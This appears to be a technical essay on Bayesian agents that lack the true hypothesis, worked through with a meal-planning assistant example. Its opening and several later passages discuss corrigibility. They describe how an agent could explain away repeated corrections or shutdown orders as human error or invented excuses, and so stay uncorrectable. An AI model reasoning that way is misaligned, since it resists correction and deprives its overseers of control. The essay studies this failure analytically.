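Some people expect a sufficiently capable agent to notice a missing hypothesis without a special alarm. Jeremy Gillen's forum post *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* argues that developers who repair only the faults they can see will miss those that appear under new conditions. In the comments, Gillen also appeals to the argument about fully updated deference, which concerns an agent that has already learned all it can from people. A commenter disagrees, using the example of people trying to shut down such an agent and thereby giving it about 30 bits of evidence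 against its view of what they want, equivalent to a one-in-a-billion event. The commenter argues that the agent should find a gap in its hypothesis space more plausible than such a coincidence, and should look for new hypotheses that fit both the old data and the new. According to the commenter, an agent that failed to do so would reason worse than people do, and so would hopefully not be very dangerous.

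*Requirements for a STEM-capable AGI Value Learner (my Case for Less Doom)* offers some support for this view. It argues that any agent able to do science must weigh conflicting hypotheses, and must start from fallible guesses about their probabilities because it lacks the computing power for a universal prior. Such an agent would at least have reason to question those guesses.

The commenter also claims, wrongly, that Bayesian agents always remain correctable because the next update always has an even chance of lowering their confidence. An agent expects its confidence to stay the same on average, but a rare large fall can balance frequent small rises. The agent described earlier, which gave odds of 999 to 1 that its user preferred vanilla, assigned only a 5 per cent chance to a request that would lower its confidence. Also, no amount of evidence can raise the probability of a hypothesis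 that starts at zero.

The 30-bit threshold needs a more exact definition. Total surprisal is unsuitable because it passes 30 bits after about 64 meals even with the satisfied user. One alternative is to convert a p-value p into −log₂ p bits, a measure Greenland (2021) defends in *There are natural scores*. Six or more rejections in ten meals then give 12.7 bits. Greenland notes that these bits count against a hypothesis only if one takes the background assumptions for granted. Otherwise they count against the hypothesis and the assumptions together. For an agent learning preferences, those assumptions include its model of human error. Another option is to count the sceptic's winnings. With six rejections in every ten meals, the bet on random choice would reach 30 bits after about 29 meals.

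Waiting for 29 observations is reasonable when each is a dinner, but not when each is an order to shut down. Repeated corrections also don't necessarily add to the agent's total surprise. Suppose the ice-cream agent's hypothesis space omits a preference for chocolate, and the agent assumes that one vanilla lover in twenty asks for chocolate. The first request then carries 4.3 bits of surprise. If the agent treats each request as a separate lapse, seven requests bring the total past 30 bits. If it attributes them to a permanent bias, it fully expects every request after the first, so the total stays at 4.3 bits and the agent has no reason to suspect that a hypothesis is missing.

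So the argument works only for an agent whose account of human error cannot explain away whatever people do. The commenter recognises part of this problem, and requires the people at the off switch to look frightened by a real mistake and not merely confused. But an agent with an inadequate value model may be bad at telling the two apart. Bayes' rule also has no step for inventing hypotheses, so designers would have to add one. Even then, the agent might invent a new theory of human error instead of a new theory of human values.

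### Whether an alarm needs a rival

Many Bayesians would object to the 30-bit rule on principle. In their view, evidence counts against a model only if some rival model made that evidence more probable. Low probability alone is not enough, because improbable things happen all the time, as every long record shows. The claim that "a hypothesis is missing" is not yet a rival, because it makes no predictions.

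The betting alarm answers this objection because, as Shafer proves, every bet against a model implies a rival. Multiplying each possible return by the probability the model gave that outcome produces the rival's probabilities, and the return is the likelihood ratio of the rival to the model. But the sceptic need not believe in this or any other rival, and can bet on a whim. The agent can therefore detect the misfit without first thinking of the true explanation. It only needs a rival vague enough to do reasonably well whichever of many explanations is true.

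For example, under one possible rival, the user rejects meals at a fixed but unknown rate, with every rate from 0 to 1 equally likely. This rival gives the particular sequence of ten responses a probability of 1 in 2,310, which is 660 times the probability the model gave it. A more flexible rival could have separate unknown rates for salty and unsalted meals. The table shows the winnings from a one-dollar bet on each rival. Where the hypotheses give different ratios, the table uses the smallest.

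| Rival | Original ten meals, β = 2 | Same meals, β = 0 | Salty meals quick, β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 1,488 | 1 | 0.36 |
| One unknown rejection rate | 660 | 0.44 | 0.16 |
| Separate unknown rates for salty and unsalted meals | 43,500 | 29 | 10 |

In the first column, the single unknown rate loses little by being vague and still passes 100 comfortably. In the other two columns, neither of the first two rivals makes any money, so a rival can also fail by being vague about the wrong thing. Separate rates make money in every column but pass 100 only in the first. If ten more meals followed the same pattern, their winnings in the last column would reach about 1,100.

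Like the earlier check on salty meals, the bet on separate rates needs records that show which meals were salty. If the records list twenty attributes, the agent can divide its dollar equally among twenty such rivals. The bet on salt alone would then bring in about 2,200 in the first column, even if the other nineteen lost everything, and the limit on false alarms still holds. (These rivals only place bets. Giving a vague rival a share of the agent's prior probability would turn it into a catch-all hypothesis, which stands for everything the agent has not thought of.)

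Comparing the rivals also gives some evidence about the cause. Separate rates predicted the original record 29 times better than random choice did, which suggests that the user was not simply careless. But a user who wrongly believes that salty meals contain something she is allergic to would reject the same six dinners, and no bet on her acceptances and rejections can distinguish her from a user who dislikes salt.

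## Nonparametric priors that grow with the data

An alarm can show that an agent's hypotheses fit badly, but it doesn't change them. A nonparametric prior may help because it has parameters whose number can grow as observations arrive. With such a prior, the meal assistant could add hypotheses when the existing ones explain its user's choices poorly. Whether it would eventually add one that includes salt depends on the components from which new hypotheses are built.

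### The Dirichlet process

The Dirichlet process is a prior for sorting observations into clusters when nobody knows how many clusters there are. Statisticians explain it with a restaurant that has unlimited tables. Each customer is an observation, and everyone at a table shares the same parameters, such as the weights of a reward function. Michini and How, in *Bayesian Nonparametric Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the seating rule. Once n customers have sat down, the next one

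- joins a table that already has c people with probability c/(n + α)
- starts a new table with probability α/(n + α)

The concentration parameter α controls how likely the next customer is to start a new table. With α = 1 and ten customers seated, that probability is 1/11. The number of tables grows slowly at this α, with ten customers occupying 2.9 tables on average, 100 occupying 5.2 and 1,000 occupying 7.5.

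These are prior probabilities, which the agent multiplies by the probability of the new observation under each table's parameters. A new table gets its parameters from a base distribution. Suppose the meal assistant has put ten evenings in one cluster, whose weights give cheap quick meals a 0.1 chance of rejection. Under the base distribution, a new cluster is equally likely to give them a 0.1 or a 0.9 chance. If the user rejects one such meal on the eleventh evening, the probability that the evening belongs to a new cluster is 33 per cent. If she rejects two that evening, it is 80 per cent. A rise in this probability can therefore warn the agent that its existing clusters fit the user's behaviour worse than the base distribution does.

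### Several rewards from one body of behaviour

In *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Reward Functions*, Choi and Kim combine this prior with Ramachandran and Amir's method. They assume each recorded sequence of actions follows one reward function, but different sequences may follow different ones. The algorithm alternates between two steps. It proposes an existing or new cluster for each sequence, using the seating rule and how well the cluster's reward fits the sequence. Then it adjusts each cluster's weights to fit the sequences assigned to it.

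They tested it on the video game *Mario Bros*, with three recorded games from each of four players. All four tried to finish the level. The expert also collected coins and killed enemies, the coin collector avoided killing, the enemy killer avoided coins, and the fourth player avoided both. The reward had eight yes-or-no features, and the algorithm did not know who had played which game or how many players there were. It found five clusters:

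| Cluster | Games assigned to it | Weight on killing an enemy | Weight on collecting a coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All three of the expert's, one of the coin collector's | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | Two of the coin collector's | −0.81 | 1.00 |
| 3 | Two of the enemy killer's | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 4 | One of the enemy killer's | 1.00 | −0.42 |
| 5 | All three of the fourth player's | −1.00 | −1.00 |

The method put only one game with the wrong player, although it split the enemy killer's games between two clusters. An older method, which needs a preset limit on the number of clusters, did worse. With a limit of eight, it put two of the enemy killer's games with those of the player who avoided killing.

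Michini and How used the same prior to divide a single demonstrator's behaviour into subgoals. In one test, a simulated agent on a 20-by-20 grid visited three places in turn and returned to its starting point. Three methods that look for a single reward function did not settle on an answer, while theirs found all four subgoals. To save computation, they let the algorithm consider only places that the demonstrator had visited. If someone stopped the demonstrator before she reached a goal, that goal would therefore be missing from the hypothesis space.

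This kind of growth can repair some faults. Two clusters with opposite weights could describe the user who likes cheap quick dinners on weekdays and expensive slow ones on special occasions, which no single weighted sum could do. A change of mind, or a second person using the same account, could also show up as a new cluster.

### Curved reward functions

A Gaussian process is a prior over whole functions, so the designer doesn't need to choose a formula for the reward. It treats the rewards of any finite set of outcomes as jointly normal, and a function called the kernel determines how strongly they vary together. Levine, Popović and Koltun, in *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes*, start from a kernel of this form:

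covariance of r(x) and r(x′) = s² × exp(−½ Σ λⱼ(xⱼ − x′ⱼ)²)

Here xⱼ is the value of feature j for outcome x, and s² is the variance of a single reward. The learned number λⱼ measures how relevant feature j is. Outcomes that are alike on every relevant feature get similar rewards, and the reward can otherwise rise, fall and bend to fit the data.

One of their tests used a driver who goes as fast as possible but, when within two car lengths of the police, never exceeds double the speed of traffic. The penalty depends on speed and distance jointly, so a weighted sum of the two cannot express it. The Gaussian process recovered the rule from human demonstrations in a driving simulator more accurately than the linear methods did.

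Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2020), in *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning*, learned nonlinear rewards from comparisons. Ten people each assigned different scores to eight mini-golf targets, and the robot had no access to those scores. It showed them pairs of shots and asked which they preferred. The only features were the speed and angle of the shot. After 15 well-chosen questions, the Gaussian process predicted 74 per cent of answers to new comparisons, against 62 per cent for a linear reward. People rated the Gaussian process's best shot 6.9 out of 9 on average, and the linear model's 3.4. A linear reward is always highest at an extreme speed or angle, so the linear model could not pick out a shot at a target in the middle.

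Researchers still use the approach. *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026) puts a Gaussian process prior on the reward and learns β at the same time. For speed, it approximates the process with a fixed, finite set of functions, which limits how much the model can grow in practice.

### What growth does about salt

In the meal assistant, a new cluster is another weighting of price and time. If the weights must still be positive and sum to 1, every possible cluster assigns a value of 1.1 to each of the ten cheap, quick meals, so adding clusters can't change the values of these meals.

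Suppose the assistant also allows negative weights and treats each meal as a separate customer. It can then put the four accepted meals in a cluster that likes cheap quick food and the six rejected ones in a cluster that dislikes it. This explains the record well. For the next cheap quick meal, with α = 1 and an even chance that a new cluster would reject it, the predicted probability of rejection is

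(4/11) × 0.1 + (6/11) × 0.9 + (1/11) × 0.5 = 0.57

The prediction is the same whether the meal is salty or not. The assistant has mistaken a consistent dislike of salt for changing moods.

A Gaussian process over price and time has the same blind spot. From the kernel, the variance of the difference between two rewards is

2s² × (1 − exp(−½ Σ λⱼ(xⱼ − x′ⱼ)²))

which is zero if the two meals have the same price and preparation time. The assistant is therefore certain, before it sees any data, that two such meals are worth the same, however salty one of them is. The table assumes a prior mean of 0, s = 1 and β = 2 for the Gaussian process.

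| Model after the original ten meals | Predicted rejection, salty meal | Predicted rejection, unsalted meal |
|---|---|---|
| Three fixed hypotheses | 10% | 10% |
| Two clusters, negative weights allowed | 57% | 57% |
| Gaussian process over price and time | 59% | 59% |
| Fixed hypotheses plus the dislike of salt described earlier | 90% | 10% |

Growth has also made the fault harder to detect. Six rejections in ten had a probability of 1 in 6,800 under the fixed hypotheses but are unremarkable under either flexible model, so only comparing salty with unsalted meals would still reveal the fault.

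The effect is worse when all the salty meals are quick and all the unsalted ones are cheap. After twenty such meals, the bet on separate rejection rates for salty and unsalted food turned one dollar into about $1,100 against the fixed hypotheses. Against a Gaussian process that treats quick and cheap meals as unrelated, the same bet leaves 63 cents, because the process has already learned separate values for the two kinds. In this record, the quick meals are the salty ones and the cheap meals are the unsalted ones. The process fits every choice but will still recommend a very cheap salty soup.

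Levine and colleagues suggest that an agent could ask for more demonstrations where the reward's variance is high. This would help with unfamiliar prices and times. But the variance at a given price and time falls as the assistant serves more meals there, so the assistant would stop asking even though it had never considered how salty the meals were. As in Berk's theorem, more data bring it closer to the best hypothesis available to it, which here is the best function of price and time.

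The mini-golf robot did not have this problem because the speed and angle of a shot largely determine where the ball goes. Its inputs therefore contained what people cared about, and only the formula was wrong. A meal's price and preparation time, by contrast, do not determine how salty it is.

### Features that nobody supplied

Another nonparametric prior, the Indian buffet process, adds features instead of clusters. Each customer represents an observation and can take several dishes, which represent its features, rather than sitting at a single table as in the restaurant. The first customer takes a random number of dishes, α on average. Customer i takes each dish already sampled with probability m/i, where m is the number of earlier customers who took it, and then tries α/i new dishes on average.

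In *Bayesian Nonparametric Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Choi and Kim used this prior to build features for a reward. They assume an expert has supplied every basic yes-or-no property that might matter. The algorithm combines these properties using "and" and "not", then learns a weight for each combination. On 500 trips by ten San Francisco taxis, it predicted 86 per cent of turns, compared with 77 per cent for always taking the shortest path and 85 per cent for the best earlier method they tried.

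The prior allows infinitely many features, but the number of different combinations is finite. A combination can require, forbid or ignore each of the M basic properties, so there are at most 3ᴹ combinations. If the meal assistant's properties are "cheap" and "quick", there are nine, and none of them involves salt.

The buffet can avoid this limit if the new features belong to the meals themselves and are not built from price and time. The assistant could then mark the six rejected meals as sharing a hidden property without knowing that it was salt. This is useful only if the log identifies each dish, so that the assistant can recognise it when offering it again. The log would not show whether a dish the assistant had never served had the property, though other users' responses or the recipe might help.

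A feature learned from raw data, for example by a neural network, can similarly distinguish only between options that the data describes differently. If the log records only price and time, and two dishes match on both, no amount of learning can separate them. If the log also includes ingredients, a network might learn a feature for salt without anyone having named it. An agent that may later need to question its features should therefore keep the dish names, recipes and circumstances of each choice, as well as the scores it computed from them.

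Bıyık and colleagues note that Gaussian processes become slow with many inputs, and that feeding in a robot's whole trajectory is often unrealistic, so someone still has to design the features. More inputs also mean more chance patterns, though learning how relevant each input is helps with this. In a simulated grid world, Levine and colleagues' method continued to do well with 32 demonstrations as the number of object colours rose from 2 to 12, only two of which mattered.

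### When growing priors go wrong

Even when a nonparametric prior covers the truth, the agent may not find it. Statisticians call a prior consistent if the posterior concentrates on the truth as data accumulate. Diaconis and Freedman (1986), in *On the Consistency of Bayes Estimates*, show that even the Dirichlet process can be inconsistent. If an observation has finitely many possible values, a prior is consistent as long as it does not exclude the truth, but with infinitely many values the posterior can settle on a wrong answer even when the prior gives positive probability to every neighbourhood of the right one.

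In their main example, a statistician estimates an unknown quantity from repeated measurements. The errors are symmetric around zero, but their distribution is otherwise unknown, so she gives it a prior based on the Dirichlet process. For some error distributions with three peaks, her estimate never converges. However many measurements she takes, it is about equally likely to be too high or too low by roughly the same fixed amount. The ordinary mean or median would converge to the true value.

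An agent that learns what a person wants and how she makes mistakes has a similar task, since it must separate a stable quantity from errors of unknown shape. The analogy has limits, because Diaconis and Freedman also argue that the estimate is consistent if the error distribution rises to a single peak and then falls. But the example shows that a more flexible model of human error can spoil an estimate that a simpler method would get right.

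The agent would not expect this to happen. Joseph Doob proved in 1948 that the cases in which the posterior fails to converge on the truth have probability zero under the agent's own prior. So every such agent is certain in advance that it will learn the truth, even if it will not. Small changes to a prior can also matter. *Consistency of Bayes estimates for nonparametric regression* (Diaconis and Freedman, 1998) studies priors that mix models using more and more yes-or-no variables. The estimates are always consistent if the distributions inside each model are normal, but usually not if they are flat.

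The number of clusters is unreliable for a different reason. In *A simple example of Dirichlet process mixture inconsistency*, Miller and Harrison (2013) fit a Dirichlet process mixture of normal distributions to data from one normal distribution. They show that the probability of a single cluster, the correct number, goes to zero as the data grow. Their companion paper, *Inconsistency of Pitman-Yor process mixtures for the number of components* (2013), extends the failure to find the correct number to many other kinds of cluster.

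The seating rule helps to explain this. With ten observations and α = 1, the prior probability that all ten share a table is 1/10. The probability that nine share a table and one sits alone is 1/9, because any of the ten could be the odd one out. A cluster with one member is hard to rule out from the data, since its parameters can be close to those of the main cluster. The mixture can still estimate the overall distribution well, because tiny extra clusters hardly affect the estimate.

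*Bayesian nonparametric mixture inconsistency for the number of components* (2022) reports that putting an explicit prior on the number of clusters avoids the problem under fairly general conditions. This requires the data to come from a finite mixture of the assumed kind. Otherwise, extra clusters may appear only because the model assumes the wrong cluster shape.

Approximate computation adds further errors. Katupilla and Lakshminath (2026), in *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling*, pooled 20 demonstrations from two simulated experts. After 500 rounds with α = 5, their algorithm found two clusters and sorted every demonstration correctly. After 300 rounds, it produced three clusters for values of α up to 5, and four when α was 7 or 10. With three experts, it sorted the demonstrations poorly at every value of α. On one map, an expert who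 liked blue objects had none to approach and only avoided red ones, so it behaved much like another expert.

A new cluster is therefore weak evidence that the old hypotheses were inadequate. The meal assistant would do better to test whether the new cluster predicts later choices than to count its clusters.

### A prior over every computable hypothesis

Ray Solomonoff proposed the extreme version of this strategy in the 1960s, a prior that includes every hypothesis a computer could express. Each hypothesis is a program that predicts observations, and a program of L bits gets a weight of 2⁻ᴸ, so simpler hypotheses start out more probable. The agent's predictions can then fall behind those of an L-bit program by at most about L bits in total.

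This hypothesis space would include salt from the start. Over the original ten meals, the salt hypothesis gained 19 bits on its rivals. If its program were 100 bits longer than theirs, it would catch up after about 53 meals of the same kind, provided the log showed which meals were salty.

No computer can carry out this calculation exactly, because no general method can determine which programs will ever produce a prediction. Nor can a computable substitute cover every computable hypothesis. Take any program that always gives a probability for the next bit, 0 or 1. A second program can run the first and output whichever bit it considers less likely. The resulting sequence is perfectly computable, yet the first program loses at least one bit on every prediction, forever. Practical versions limit the length and running time of the programs they consider, which makes the hypothesis space finite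 again. (Adding a hypothesis that the prior did not contain is a separate problem.)

The full prior also has a grain-of-truth problem. It covers only computable processes, but an agent that used it would be uncomputable, so a world containing that agent, or another like it, may lie outside the agent's hypothesis space. The meal assistant's user responds to its suggestions, so even a model of her dinners has to include the assistant. *Embedded Agency* discusses reflective oracles, a mathematical device that lets idealised agents of this kind reason about one another consistently. These oracles solve a version of the problem, but only for agents with unlimited computing power.

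Unlimited computing power would not make up for missing data either. If the assistant's log contained only price, time and the user's answers, the assistant could not distinguish salty meals from unsalted ones even with the full prior, unless the order of the meals revealed which were which. If the log also recorded salt, the assistant would learn to predict her rejections, but her answers alone still could not show whether she dislikes salt or has the mistaken fear of an allergy described earlier. If two programs always give the same predictions, their relative probabilities depend only on their lengths, so observing more dinners will not change them.

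## Reserving probability for hypotheses not yet conceived

Even a prior over a very large set of hypotheses can leave out the true one. An agent can allow for this by reserving some probability, say 5 per cent, for a catch-all hypothesis that none of the explicitly stated hypotheses is true. If the stated hypotheses all predict the evidence badly, the agent can then shift probability from them to the catch-all. However, Bayes' rule requires the probability of the evidence under every hypothesis, and the catch-all makes no predictions.

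### From the tempering condition to open-minded Bayesianism

Philosophers of science needed a catch-all because scientists keep thinking of new theories. In *Vindication*, Shimony restates the tempering condition, the main principle of his 1970 essay on scientific inference. Under this condition, a seriously proposed hypothesis should start with enough probability to have a chance of being accepted by the end of an investigation. Shimony traces the principle to Harold Jeffreys, who stated it in 1939.

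Paul Teller complained that the essay never fully defined "seriously proposed". Shimony replied that researchers already use a vague but powerful criterion, which is whether a proposal arose in circumstances that have led to good guesses in the past. For a meal-planning assistant, a user's complaint that the soup was too salty would presumably be such a circumstance.

The 1970 essay also included a catch-all for everything that nobody had yet seriously proposed. According to *New Theory about Old Evidence* (Wenmackers and Romeijn, 2016), the essay advised against giving the catch-all a number. The paper also quotes the philosopher John Earman, who in 1992 described new theories as "shaven off" from the catch-all and worried that each would get less probability than the last.

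Wenmackers and Romeijn turn these ideas into a formal scheme called open-minded Bayesianism. In this scheme a hypothesis is a set of probability assignments, each of which gives a probability to every possible piece of evidence. A precise hypothesis, such as a 0.6 chance of heads, contains just one assignment. The catch-all contains every assignment that the stated hypotheses leave out. The scheme then works as follows:

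1. The catch-all gets a prior τ, which has no numerical value. The stated hypotheses share the remaining 1 − τ in whatever proportions the agent would otherwise have used.
2. When evidence E arrives, the agent applies Bayes' rule. The posterior of a stated hypothesis H is P(H) × P(E | H) / (S + τ × x(E)), where S is the sum of the same product over all the stated hypotheses and x(E) is the unknown probability of the evidence under the catch-all. No posterior has a definite value, but the unknown terms cancel from the ratio of any two stated hypotheses.
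3. When someone proposes a new theory, the agent splits the catch-all into the new hypothesis and a smaller catch-all. It gives the new hypothesis a prior retroactively and works out how well it would have predicted the evidence so far. The ratios among the old hypotheses stay the same.

The agent can also leave out the unknown terms and treat all its probabilities as conditional on one of the stated hypotheses being true. Wenmackers and Romeijn recommend this "silent" form for everyday learning and the "vocal" form, which includes the unknown terms, for when a new theory appears.

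Their example is a food inspector who assumes that each dish has a 1 per cent chance of infection in a careful kitchen and a 20 per cent chance in a careless one. She tests five dishes and all are positive. The probability of that result is one in ten billion for a careful kitchen and about one in 3,000 for a careless one, so she becomes almost certain that the kitchen is careless. Then it occurs to her that her test strips may be contaminated, which would make five positives certain. If she gives all three hypotheses equal priors, contaminated strips are 3,125 times as probable as a careless kitchen.

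The inspector's new hypothesis is about her instrument, not the kitchen. An agent that learns from corrections faces the same ambiguity, because its catch-all hypothesis can cover unlisted human errors as well as unlisted preferences.

### Adding salt to the list

The meal assistant assigned a 98.7 per cent probability to the hypothesis that its user cares only about price, because the salty meals happened to be the quick ones. When the user complained about salt, the assistant added a hypothesis under which price and time matter equally and salt lowers a meal's value by 2.2.

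Suppose the catch-all had a prior of 5 per cent, and the assistant moves 1 percentage point of it to the new hypothesis. The stated hypotheses, including the new one, now have 96 per cent between them, so the new one's share is 1/96, or about 0.01. The ten responses have a probability of 0.29 under the new hypothesis, compared with an average of 0.0009 under the old ones. The table shows probabilities conditional on one of the stated hypotheses being true.

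| Hypothesis | After ten meals, without salt | Revised prior | After ten meals, with salt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only price matters | 0.987 | 0.33 | 0.228 |
| Both matter equally | 0.013 | 0.33 | 0.003 |
| Only time matters | 0.00005 | 0.33 | 0.00001 |
| Both matter equally, and she dislikes salt | – | 0.01 | 0.769 |

After the revision, the first hypothesis is still about 75 times as probable as the second, but the three old hypotheses together now have only 23 per cent of the probability. The assistant has learned from old evidence without serving another meal. Ordinary Bayesian updating could not have done this, because the salt hypothesis would have started with zero probability and stayed there.

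### Overfitted newcomers

If the true hypothesis is on an ordinary Bayesian agent's list from the start, then with probability 1 the agent's predictions for the next observation converge to the true probabilities. Sterkenburg and de Heide (2021), in *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism*, prove that an open-minded agent has the same guarantee once someone has proposed the truth, provided the number of new hypotheses is limited. The guarantee does not hold if false hypotheses can keep arriving forever.

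The silent form fails most easily, because it does not limit the probability a new hypothesis can receive. Suppose a coin lands heads 90 per cent of the time, and the agent already has the correct hypothesis. Every so often someone proposes a new hypothesis that the next toss will certainly be tails, and the agent gives it a probability of 15 per cent. Each time, the agent puts the chance of tails at 15 per cent or more, when the true chance is 10 per cent, and this error can recur forever.

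Sterkenburg and de Heide show that a limited catch-all does not solve the problem either, even though all the newcomers must share one fixed supply of prior probability. Their counterexample uses a fair coin, with the true hypothesis again on the list. The first newcomer gets half of the catch-all's prior, the second a quarter, and so on. Each newcomer is overfitted, or tailored to the accidents of past data. It gives the exact sequence of tosses so far a probability of 1, then makes a biased prediction about the next toss.

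If the catch-all started with 5 per cent, the tenth newcomer has a prior of only about one in 20,000. But suppose it arrives 20 tosses after the ninth and assigns probability one to each of those tosses, while every other hypothesis assigned one half. The newcomer then gains a factor of 2²⁰, or about a million, over all the others, which raises its odds to about 50 to 1 in favour. If it assigns a probability of 0.9 to heads on the next toss, the agent's own probability will be close to 0.9. The newcomer soon loses its lead, but an eleventh can take the lead in the same way after a slightly longer wait.

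A hypothesis added after the data arrive gets credit for predictions that came too late for the agent to use. The agent itself predicted the 20 tosses no better than chance. The same problem can arise with the meal assistant. A hypothesis that its user rejects whatever she is offered on exactly the six dates when she did reject something gives her ten responses a probability of 1, compared with 0.29 for the salt hypothesis. With equal priors, it would be favored by more than 3 to 1. An agent could explain away her whole record by inventing a new excuse for each correction, such as a distraction that happened to affect her on those six evenings.

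Sterkenburg and de Heide, borrowing from research on online learning, propose giving a new hypothesis no credit for fitting past observations. Their "forward-looking" agent treats the hypothesis as though it had predicted the past exactly as well as the agent did. The hypothesis therefore enters with a posterior equal to its prior, and only later observations can raise that posterior. Because the priors of all new hypotheses come out of one limited catch-all, false ones can no longer keep distorting the agent's predictions. Once someone proposes the true hypothesis, the agent's predictions for the next observation converge on the true probabilities.

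This guarantee is weaker than the ordinary one, which covers predictions about the whole future. Sterkenburg and de Heide suspect that the stronger version also holds but have not proved it. The result also assumes that a fixed rule, possibly unknown to the agent, determines which hypotheses arrive after which data and what probability they get. It covers only what to do with a new hypothesis, not when the agent should look for one or how anyone would think of it.

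The forward-looking rule makes an agent slower to respond to correction. Under this rule, the salt hypothesis enters at 1 per cent instead of 77, because the six rejections that prompted it no longer count in its favour. It reaches 53 per cent after ten more meals of the same kind and 99 per cent after twenty. Six or twelve more unwanted dinners may be acceptable in return for protection against hypotheses tailored to past data, but the delay would not be worth it if the corrections were orders to shut down. An agent with a long log could partly avoid the delay by using some of its records to think of a new hypothesis and the rest to test it.

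### A hypothesis with no likelihood

Open-minded Bayesianism explains how to take a new hypothesis into account. An agent also needs to know when to suspect that it is missing one, so the catch-all must be able to gain probability. Suppose the assistant gives its catch-all a probability of 5 per cent and assumes that the catch-all gives each response a probability of 0.5. In the original example, where all ten meals were equally cheap and quick, the six rejections then raise the catch-all's probability to 98.7 per cent.

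This apparent success comes almost entirely from the assumed value of 0.5. The table shows what happens to the same 5 per cent under other assumptions.

| What the catch-all is assumed to predict | Original ten meals | Salty meals quick |
|---|---|---|
| Each response has a probability of 0.5 | 98.7% | 5.3% |
| One rejection rate for all meals, any rate equally likely | 97% | 2.4% |
| Separate unknown rates for salty and unsalted meals | 99.96% | 62% |
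| The same as the stated hypotheses | 5% | 5% |
| A 0.95 chance of accepting every meal | 0.1% | Almost 0 |

The meaning of "none of the above" gives no reason to prefer one row over another, because it covers both users who dislike salt and users who accept nearly everything. In the second column, the probability of a catch-all with the 0.5 assumption hardly changes, even though the assistant is by then almost certain of a false hypothesis.

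Like the likelihood-ratio alarm, the 0.5 does not distinguish a faulty value model from a careless user. Suppose the assistant gives 5 per cent to the catch-all, 5 per cent to a careless user and 90 per cent to its three stated hypotheses. After the original ten meals, the catch-all and the careless user each have a probability of 49.7 per cent.

In *Rationality and Objectivity in Science or Tom Kuhn Meets Tom Bayes*, Salmon calls the likelihood on the catch-all utterly intractable. His example is the nineteenth-century contest between the wave and particle theories of light. The catch-all included every theory of light that nobody had yet thought of, some of which would have made the known evidence certain. But a few good theories do not determine how well such a huge collection predicts as a whole. He argues that estimating this would require guessing the future history of science.

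His way out is to compare stated theories only with each other:

P(T₁ | E) / P(T₂ | E) = (P(T₁) / P(T₂)) × (P(E | T₁) / P(E | T₂))

This equation leaves out the catch-all. Salmon, like Thomas Kuhn, holds that scientists do not abandon a theory until they have a rival to replace it, so an equation that only compares existing theories is enough for them. The meal assistant also needs to detect when all its hypotheses are inadequate, and this equation can't help because a failure they all share cancels out of their ratios.

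### Keeping a set of probabilities

An agent can keep a set of likelihoods for the catch-all, instead of making up a single one, and see which conclusions hold under all of them. In *Scope of Bayesian Reasoning*, Kyburg describes the natural extension of Bayes' theorem, which updates each probability function in the set separately. He notes that the statistician Ronald Fisher would have rejected this because Fisher thought the theorem applied only where there is an exact prior.

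If the catch-all may give the evidence any probability from 0 to 1, the set is useless. After the original ten meals, the posterior of the catch-all could be anything from 0 to 99.999 per cent. But a modest restriction helps a good deal. Suppose the assistant assumes only that the catch-all gives each response a probability between 0.3 and 0.7:

| Record of ten meals | Lowest posterior of the catch-all | Highest posterior |
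|---|---|---|
| Six rejections | 32% | 99.96% |
| One rejection | Almost 0 | 3.7% |

The catch-all hypothesis started with a probability of 5 per cent. Six rejections raise that probability for every likelihood in the range, while one rejection lowers it. After six rejections, the assistant can therefore report that the catch-all has become more probable without claiming to know by how much. It still has to justify the range, which includes the likelihood that a careless user would produce the same rejections.

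An agent that uses a set of probabilities needs a rule for choosing actions, since the best action may differ between members of the set. Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced in 2020, provides one. Each hypothesis is a set of possible environments, and the agent chooses the policy with the best expected value in the worst environment of the set. If it has several hypotheses, it averages their worst-case values, weighted by prior probability.

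Infra-Bayesianism is attractive because a hypothesis can be true without being complete. For example, a hypothesis can specify that every second bit of a sequence is 0 and leave the other bits entirely open. The agent's list of hypotheses then needs to include only a correct partial description of the world, not a complete one. Where the agent can learn which descriptions hold, it does about as well in the long run as a correct one guarantees. Infra-Bayesianism therefore directly addresses at least the predictive part of the problem of unrealizable truths.

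For example, the meal assistant could adopt the hypothesis that any cheap, quick meal has between a 0.05 and 0.95 chance of acceptance, and that this chance may change from night to night for unknown reasons. A user who accepts one salty meal in ten and nine unsalted meals in ten fits that hypothesis, even though the assistant has no concept of salt. If an accepted meal is worth 1 and a rejected one −1, the worst-case value of ordering without asking is 0.05 − 0.95, or −0.9. Doing nothing is worth 0, so the assistant would prefer it. But the same worst-case value applies to unsalted meals, nine in ten of which the user would have accepted.

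An agent that updates every member of the set in Kyburg's way, and then plans for the worst case, can come to prefer abandoning a plan that it had good reason to make. Kosoy and Appel deal with this by attaching to each member a number that records the value the plan would have had if events had gone differently. They take the agent's utility function as given, so in the example somebody had to tell the assistant that a rejected meal is worth −1.

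### When a new idea changes the old odds

Economists have studied the same problem as growing awareness, meaning what happens to a person's beliefs when she becomes aware of possibilities that had never occurred to her. Karni and Vierø (2013), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, propose a rule much like the one for splitting a catch-all. If A and B are two incompatible possibilities she already knew about, then

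P(A) / P(B) before = P(A) / P(B) after

Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, accept that conceiving a new hypothesis should leave the relative probabilities of the old ones unchanged when the hypotheses are mutually exclusive theories, but deny that rationality requires this in general. In one of their examples, you see your partner, who had said she would be working late, enter your best friend's house. You conclude that they are having an affair and are not just warm friends. Then someone points out that they may be planning your surprise birthday party. You had not considered this possibility, and thinking of it makes friendship more probable relative to an affair.

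They call this expansion, in which the new possibility lies outside the old ones. In refinement, a new distinction divides the old possibilities. For example, you may wonder whether tonight's film is a thriller or a comedy, and then realise that its language may be simple or difficult. If you think the cinema's owner prefers simple films, and you associate simple language with thrillers, a thriller now seems more likely than before.

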